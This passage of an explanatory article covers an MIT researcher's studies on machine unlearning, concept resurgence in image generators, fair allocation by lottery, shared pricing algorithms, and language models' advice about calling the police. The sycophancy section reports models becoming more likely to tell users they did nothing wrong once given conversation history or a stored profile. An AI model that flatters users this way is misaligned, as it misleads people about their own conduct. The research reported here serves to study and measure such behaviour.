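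In the main experiment, the model distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s, and the team deleted 5,000 images, about 40% of the data. The method was on average 2,611 times faster than retraining and 2,045 times faster than the older Newton method, with very little loss of accuracy. Results were similar when the deletions were chosen adaptively. For a lasso-type model that predicted doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the method was 30 times faster than retraining. In a third test, on digits from street signs, it was 15,036 times faster than retraining but only 17 times faster than the Newton method.

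These comparisons assume that the company must act on requests as they arrive, but GDPR allows about a month, so it could collect a month's requests and retrain once. The experiments measured only speed and accuracy, so the claim that the method removes a person's influence rests on the proof, which requires a strongly convex loss. The street-sign test met this condition by applying a simple convex model to features from a neural network that other techniques had already made private.

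### When cross-validation chose the settings

The paper's negative result concerns models whose settings were chosen by cross-validation. In these models, a person's record affects both the fitted parameters and the value of λ that cross-validation selects. The unlearning step corrects the parameters but not the choice of λ.

Suriyakumar and Wilson proved this with a small example. With n = 100, it has 99 data points at −0.01 and one at 100. The model is again a single number, and cross-validation can choose either no penalty or an infinite one, which forces the estimate to 0. The outlier leads cross-validation to choose the infinite penalty. If the person behind the outlier then asks for deletion, the unlearning step leaves the estimate at 0, because the infinite penalty still applies. Rerunning cross-validation without the outlier would select no penalty and give −0.01. The two estimates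 differ by 1/n, but the algorithm's noise is only of order 1/n² (0.0001 here, before constants), which is too small to hide the difference. The released model can therefore still reveal that the outlier was in the data.

This is a serious problem for a legal right to deletion, because tuning by cross-validation is common practice. A company could follow the algorithm correctly, cite its mathematical guarantee and still release a model that leaks information about the deleted person. Rerunning cross-validation after every request would prevent this particular leak, but would require much of the computation that unlearning is meant to avoid. The example is extreme and can't show how often such leaks happen, but it does show that the guarantee has to cover how the company chose the model as well as how it fitted the parameters. Suriyakumar and Wilson expected similar leaks from other stages,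 such as feature selection, even with methods that delete data from the fitted model exactly.

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) found a related barrier for models trained in several stages, as modern language models are. If a method uses only gradients from the data to be deleted, its results depend on the order of the earlier stages. A method that ignores that order therefore can't always match retraining.

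Wilson also worked on the underlying calculation with Omri Lev at MIT. In *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function*, Lev and Wilson (2024) give every data point a weight, normally 1, and ask how the model changes when some weights drop to 0. Cross-validation, unlearning, tracing a prediction back to its training data and checking how individual records affect fairness are all versions of this question. They replace the Hessian with an approximate Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's predicted probabilities are to its parameters. The matrix needs only first derivatives, which reduces a key operation from about four evaluations of the model to three. It also never has negative curvature, which can make a Newton step unreliable in a neural network. The accuracy proofs cover only convex problems.

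### Erased concepts that return

Image generators are far from convex, and requests to change them often concern a whole concept, such as a celebrity's face or a copyrighted character, rather than one person's record. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), which Wilson and Suriyakumar wrote with Rohan Alur, Sekhari and Manish Raghavan, tested whether such concepts stay erased. It was published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

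The team used seven methods to erase celebrities, a fictional character, objects and unsafe images from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. They then gave each model ordinary further training on other examples of the same kind of content. After erasing 100 celebrities from a model, for instance, they trained it on pictures of different celebrities. They did not choose the new images to undo the erasure. The table shows the percentage of test images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in which software recognized the erased subject.

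| Erasure method | Celebrities: before → after further training | Objects: before → after further training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0.0 → 35.5 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 83.1 → 91.3 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 |

Some erasures, such as SalUn's of objects, had barely worked. EraseDiff had removed the objects almost completely, but almost all of that effect was lost. Suriyakumar and colleagues called this return of erased concepts "concept resurgence". Sometimes a prompt for one object even produced a different, erased object, such as a car instead of an airplane.

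UCE was the most stable method. It calculates a direct change to the part of the network that links words to images, so that a celebrity's name leads to something general like "a person". The team conjectured that UCE is stable because this change is direct. They also analysed a simplified linear model, in which a concept returns when the new training gradients overlap the directions that erasure had cleared. A small overlap can have a large effect where the loss has little curvature, for the same reason that a Newton step is large there.

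In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George and colleagues (2025) independently found similar instability. According to *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), their study showed that further training on arbitrary concepts revived erased content under every method they examined. UCE is also less secure against deliberate attempts to restore erased concepts. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) restored concepts erased with UCE and ESD through light retraining, and *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) did the same for a painting style in several models, including one that used UCE. Retraining may not be necessary, since *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) found that a prompt that seems safe in one test can produce the erased concept from a different random starting point.

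Resurgence also makes responsibility harder to assign. A developer may erase a concept and publish the model, and a customer may then accidentally restore the concept. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether the developer must erase concepts permanently or whether responsibility passes to the customer, but leave the question open.

### Unlearning while a language model runs

Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025), in *UCD*, took a different approach for language models and left the original model's parameters alone. A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). UCD, short for "Unlearning via Contrastive Decoding", adjusts those probabilities with two smaller models. One has trained on the data to forget and the other on the data to keep:

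log P_new = log P_original − α(log A_forget − log A_keep)

P_original comes from the large model, the two A terms come from the small ones, and α sets the strength of the correction. Where the small models agree, the correction has no effect. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the large model gives the one from the forgotten text a probability of 80%, while the small models give it 90% and 30%. With α = 1, that token's new weight is 0.8 × 0.3/0.9 ≈ 0.27 and the other token's is 0.2 × 0.7/0.1 = 1.4. Dividing each weight by their total lowers the first token's probability to 16%.

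This method also estimates what a model would do without some of its data, but it uses small models instead of curvature. If the difference between the small models is exactly proportional to the difference retraining would make to the large one, the right α reproduces the retrained model's predictions, though in practice the match is only approximate.

The team tested a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on two benchmarks, TOFU, which uses invented author biographies, and MUSE, which uses BBC news. The goal is to match a model retrained without the deleted articles, which can often still answer some questions about them from other knowledge. On MUSE, the retrained model scored 38.1 on questions about the deleted articles and 46.2 on the rest. UCD scored 36.4 and 43.9, while the strongest competing method scored 28.8 and 34.3. Training the model only to do badly on the deleted articles reduced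 both scores to zero. UCD also ran on a 70-billion-parameter model with four graphics processors, while the leading competing methods ran out of memory on eight. The reported results use the best of four values of α, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

UCD is poorly suited to a legal right to deletion. Anyone with the original parameters can run the model without the correction, and the developer must keep a second model trained specifically on the data to be forgotten. UCD also has no formal guarantee outside the idealized case, and Suriyakumar and colleagues warn against presenting it as permanent deletion. It is more useful for a company that controls access to its model and wants to stop certain content from appearing.

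The benchmarks are also open to question. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concluded that current tests can both overstate and understate success. Some tests, for example, teach the model the missing information while checking whether it is still there. Three of the paper's authors had helped create TOFU. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Pal (2025) compared twelve methods for removing hazardous knowledge and found that multiple-choice tests often overstate success because they don't measure what the model writes in free-form answers.

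The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that selective forgetting is possible but that most methods sacrifice some practicality, completeness or robustness. In another survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), Xu, Du and colleagues also consider systems that combine a model with stored memory, document search and other tools. They find that tests of the model alone can't establish that information is gone from the rest of the system, or that it will stay gone after later updates.

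## Fair allocation and the testing of language models

At MIT, Wilson has also studied how institutions decide who gets a job interview, a place on a training programme or a kidney. If ten employers each reject 80% of applicants and judge independently, an applicant's chance of being rejected by all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If they all use the same screening model, the chance is 80%, because all ten reject the same people. Checking any one employer would not reveal this change, because none has become stricter or less accurate.

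*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023), which later shared the FAccT award, argues that excluding the same people everywhere damages equal opportunity even when each model is fair. The usual fairness tests can't detect this pattern because they examine one decision at a time, for example by checking whether equally qualified men and women have the same chance of selection.

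The argument builds on the work of the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, who calls a point that people must pass through to reach an opportunity a "bottleneck". A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and is hard to get around, and legitimate if it has a good justification. Fishkin uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams about a society with one prized role, the warrior, and one test for it at sixteen. Warriors' children do better on the test because they eat better and train earlier. Equal training for every child would remove that advantage, but a child with a gift for music would still have no prized role that used it.

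Jain and his coauthors conclude that a severe bottleneck may need fixing even if it is legitimate. They consider variety in models, criteria, procedures and decision-makers useful only as a means of giving many different people real chances. Ten differently built models could still reject the same applicants. They also imagine a rich society where one algorithm gives 99% of people a good life and excludes a different 1% each year. This society offers the pluralism they care about, even though it has only one decision-maker and one criterion.

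This definition lets an auditor compare outcomes across employers without knowing how each model works. It doesn't specify how severe a bottleneck must be before someone should intervene.

Hiring is the paper's main case. More than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use hiring software from the same vendor, HireVue. They don't necessarily reject the same people, because a vendor can adapt its model for each client. US regulators have usually compared selection rates between groups at one employer, and treat a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as a warning sign. Jain and colleagues point out that this could miss people whom every employer rejects for a gap in their employment, perhaps due to illness or childcare. The four authors recommend that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission collect data on rejections across a whole job sector. They also want the Federal Trade Commission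 to consider acting where direct competitors share a hiring algorithm.

### Lotteries for scarce resources

A single algorithm can also spread opportunities more widely if it includes some randomness. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue for this with an idea from the philosopher John Broome. In Broome's account, someone has a claim to a good if fairness gives a reason for her to have it, such as need or merit. When two patients have claims to one kidney and a hospital picks the stronger claim, it ignores the weaker one. A lottery at least gives that patient a chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim.

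Broome's view leads to two conditions: people with stronger claims should have higher chances, and everyone with a claim should have some chance. Always choosing the top-ranked person leaves the others with no chance, while a coin toss ignores the strength of claims. A weighted lottery satisfies both conditions. To fill several places, the institution draws one winner, recalculates the chances for those who remain, and draws again.

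For example, if a model predicts that one patient will gain 10 years from a kidney and another will gain 8, a lottery in proportion to those gains gives them chances of 10/18 (about 56%) and 8/18 (about 44%). The expected gain is 10 × 10/18 + 8 × 8/18, or about 9.11 years, compared with 10 for always choosing the first patient and 9 for a coin toss. The weighted lottery therefore loses nearly as many expected years as ignoring the predictions would, but it raises the second patient's chance from zero to 44%.

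This calculation takes the predictions at face value. In MIT News' *Study*, an article from July 2024, Wilson called projected lifespan "deeply uncertain" and said that even a gap of five years between patients is hard to measure. The team therefore wanted the amount of randomness to depend on the uncertainty. In one of their methods, an institution retrains its model on many random portions of the data:

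1. Anyone whom every version selects gets the resource outright.
2. The others enter a lottery for what remains, weighted by the share of versions that selected them.

Suppose 8 of 11 versions favour the first patient and 3 favour the second. The lottery then gives them chances of 8/11 and 3/11, and the expected gain on the original predictions is 9.45 years. If all 11 versions agree, there is no lottery. Without randomness, a small and perhaps accidental lead would become a certain win, and if many institutions used the same model, the same person would lose each time.

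The team used Swiss unemployment records from 2003 to test how much accuracy a lottery would lose. The task was to pick the quarter of people most likely to stay unemployed for at least a year, so that they could get help. With a random forest model, 64.3% of the people with the highest predictions did stay unemployed that long. The retraining method lowered this to 64.1%, although a lottery decided about a third of the places. With a decision tree, whose predictions varied more, a lottery decided 74% of the places and the figure fell from 62.9% to 61.5%.

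In a separate simulation, the team gave half the places to the people with the strongest claims and held a lottery for the rest among people near the cutoff. Expected benefit fell by about 2%. With more than two decision-makers, the share of people whom they all rejected fell by over 20%.

### Objections to lotteries

The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery can be very unfair when claims differ greatly. In the paper's version, one patient has a 99% chance of surviving with a kidney and the other has a 1% chance. A proportional lottery would give the kidney to the second patient one time in a hundred. Jain and colleagues respond with the partial lottery from their simulation, which leaves very strong and very weak claims out of the draw. That is sensible policy, but it gives up part of Broome's principle, because people below the cutoff band have claims but no chance of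 being selected. The retraining method also gives no chance to anyone whom no version selects.

Another objection is that lotteries waste benefit. The team replies that anyone who thinks a qualified person should have some chance can count that chance as a benefit too, and that the loss may not be real because the predictions are so uncertain. I doubt the second reply would be enough on its own. A hospital that cares only about total years gained does best on average by following its best estimate, however rough, as long as the estimate carries some information. Uncertainty reduces the expected loss from a lottery, but the reason to hold one has to come from people's claims to the resource or from the danger of repeating the same mistake everywhere.

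The team argues that the existing inconsistency of human decisions doesn't provide enough randomness, because it doesn't follow the strength of people's claims and social bias often concentrates bad outcomes on the same groups. They reject lotteries for criminal justice, where a court has to judge each defendant on the facts of the case and not in competition with others.

Wilson was cautious about how far to apply the idea. "We are offering randomization as a tool," she told MIT News in 2024. She said everyone with a stake in an allocation should decide how much randomization to use, and that how to make that decision was a separate research question. She also acknowledged a tradeoff between overall benefit and individual rights, but said it was often "relatively small".

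A milder remedy would be for institutions to use different models that are equally accurate. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this could help. There are usually many equally good selections. For example, an employer can choose 10 people from 25 qualified applicants in more than 3.2 million ways. In a healthcare case study, however, the equally good models that the team sampled produced an unrepresentative set of the equally good selections. They missed many of the less discriminatory ones, and some people still lost out repeatedly. The team attributes this to the sampling methods, the habit of always taking the top scores, and biases in the data that lead every model to rate some qualified people as risky. Switching models may therefore do much less than a lottery to spread opportunities.

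### Shared algorithms and prices

Shared models can also hurt customers. Wilson and Raghavan co-wrote *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025), on a subject close to that of their SERC grant. The paper analyses two firms that sell the same product and each use an algorithm to decide which customers get a discount. If both algorithms are 80% accurate and err independently, a customer willing to pay full price gets a discount from at least one firm 36% of the time, and a customer who can afford only the discounted price gets no discount from either firm 4% of the time. With identical algorithms of the same accuracy, both figures are 20%.

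The firms may gain from this, because a firm that charges the full price no longer risks a cheaper offer from its rival. In one example, they earn more with a shared model that is 60% accurate than with independent models that are 72% accurate. The firms do not have to agree on a price, so their conduct is hard to challenge under US antitrust law. Jo and colleagues suggest that courts could treat the deliberate choice of a less accurate model as evidence of collusion. In the version published at NeurIPS 2025, they write that US antitrust law largely fails to consider the problem. The result comes from a simplified model and an experiment with census data, so it shows that the mechanism is possible, not that firms are using it.

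### Home surveillance videos

Wilson has also tested language models with Jain and Dana Calacci, an assistant professor at Penn State. *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024) used footage from Ring, Amazon's home-camera business. Calacci and colleagues had earlier collected more than 500,000 videos that Ring users shared on Neighbors, Ring's social network.

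The team selected 928 short videos from 2019, each showing one person, from the Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York areas. Paid annotators judged that 39.4% showed an actual or attempted theft or break-in. In the others, someone waited at the door, left or talked to a resident. The team picked some videos by hand to include more people with dark skin, so 39.4% is not an estimate of how often Ring footage shows crime.

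The team gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, all since superseded, up to ten still frames from each video. In separate prompts, they asked whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police. They repeated each question three times.

| Model | Answered that a crime was happening | Advised calling the police | Advised calling the police when there was no crime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
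| GPT-4 | 0.5% | 20% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 0% | About 45% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 12% | About 45% | 43.0% |

The GPT-4 figures leave out refusals, which made up about 80% of the model's responses to the police question. GPT-4's rates therefore describe a small and unusual part of the sample.

Jain and colleagues call the mismatch between the answers "norm inconsistency". It is not always a contradiction, since a homeowner might reasonably report suspicious behaviour before any crime takes place. In one example that is harder to excuse, GPT-4 described a visitor as simply standing near the door with some papers when asked about a crime, but as possibly stealing mail when asked about the police. The study had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show whether homeowners would have been more consistent.

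The neighbourhood effect is less clear than the main result. After controlling for the activity, the time of day and other factors, the team found that GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to advise calling the police in neighbourhoods with more white residents. The estimated difference between a neighbourhood with almost no white residents and an almost entirely white one was about 31 percentage points for GPT-4 and 16 for Gemini. Claude's difference was not statistically significant. But without those controls, Gemini advised calling the police for videos that showed a crime more often in majority-white areas (64.7%) than elsewhere (51.8%). The prompts never mentioned the neighbourhood, and the team could not identify what in the images produced the effect.

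Wilson said in a September 2024 MIT News article that the "move-fast, break-things modus operandi" of deploying generative AI everywhere, especially in high-stakes settings, "deserves much more thought since it could be quite harmful". She thought similar inconsistencies were likely in health care, mortgage lending and hiring, which the study did not test. Jain suggested that the models might be learning only "arbitrary patterns or noise". Calacci was more concerned about surveillance itself, and described automated calls to the police as a "real, imminent, practical threat".

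### Sycophancy and stored user profiles

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with its user or mirror the user's views. Researchers had mostly tested it with isolated questions, although chatbots increasingly retain information about their users. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, including Wilson and Calacci, 2025) used real conversations instead. It appeared at the CHI conference in April 2026. For two weeks, 38 US students asked their everyday questions to a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini. They asked about 90 questions each on average, with totals ranging from 14 to 277.

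The team then gave these conversations to five models and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers. In a check of 300, its classifications matched the majority view of three human annotators about 82% of the time.

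In another condition, the models received a short user profile that a language model had extracted from the conversations. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversations | Change with a stored profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
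| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The profiles came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which the raw conversations lacked. That instruction may explain the large increases more than the profiles' content does, as Jain and colleagues suggest. Unrelated synthetic conversations also raised sycophancy by 5 to 15 points in three models, so some of the effect is unrelated to the user. Llama's result needs extra caution because the team excluded the 38% of real conversations that made the model produce nonsense.

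In *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Wilson told Zewe before the conference that context "really does fundamentally change how these models operate". She expected this effect to extend well beyond sycophancy, but stressed that sycophancy did not always increase. She also called for better ways to study long conversations "and how things can misalign during that long-term process". Calacci, whose comments also appear in Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report*, said testing methods were "lagging behind" the way people use the models.

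In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) reached a partly different result. They tested nine other models with invented users who had random combinations of age, personality and other traits. On cases from the same Reddit forum, personalization made the models more emotionally supportive but did not change how they assigned blame. It also made them more willing to challenge the user's view of a problem when giving general advice, but more open to the user's position in debates.

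The two studies used different models, user profiles and scoring, so they don't directly contradict each other. An especially important difference may be that Kelley and Riedl did not tell the models how to use the personal information. If the instruction to personalize caused much of the increase in sycophancy in the MIT and Penn State study, a developer might reduce it by changing that instruction, without deleting the user's profile.

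With 38 participants, the study can detect large changes in these models' answers across a varied set of real conversations. It has little power to detect small effects or differences between groups, so its finding of no significant effect of gender or politics is weak evidence that none exists. Collecting more answers per person would not solve this, because answers that draw on the same conversations are not independent.

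The sample also limits the findings on political views. The team asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain policies, and participants rated how closely the explanations matched their own politics. Conversations alone made no significant difference, but the match was closer when a model had correctly inferred the participant's views. Claude inferred these views at least somewhat accurately for 45% of participants. Even with a random sample of 38, that figure would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, and these participants were student volunteers who had all talked to the same chatbot. The study measured only what the models wrote, so it can't show whether agreeable answers changed anyone's beliefs or behaviour.
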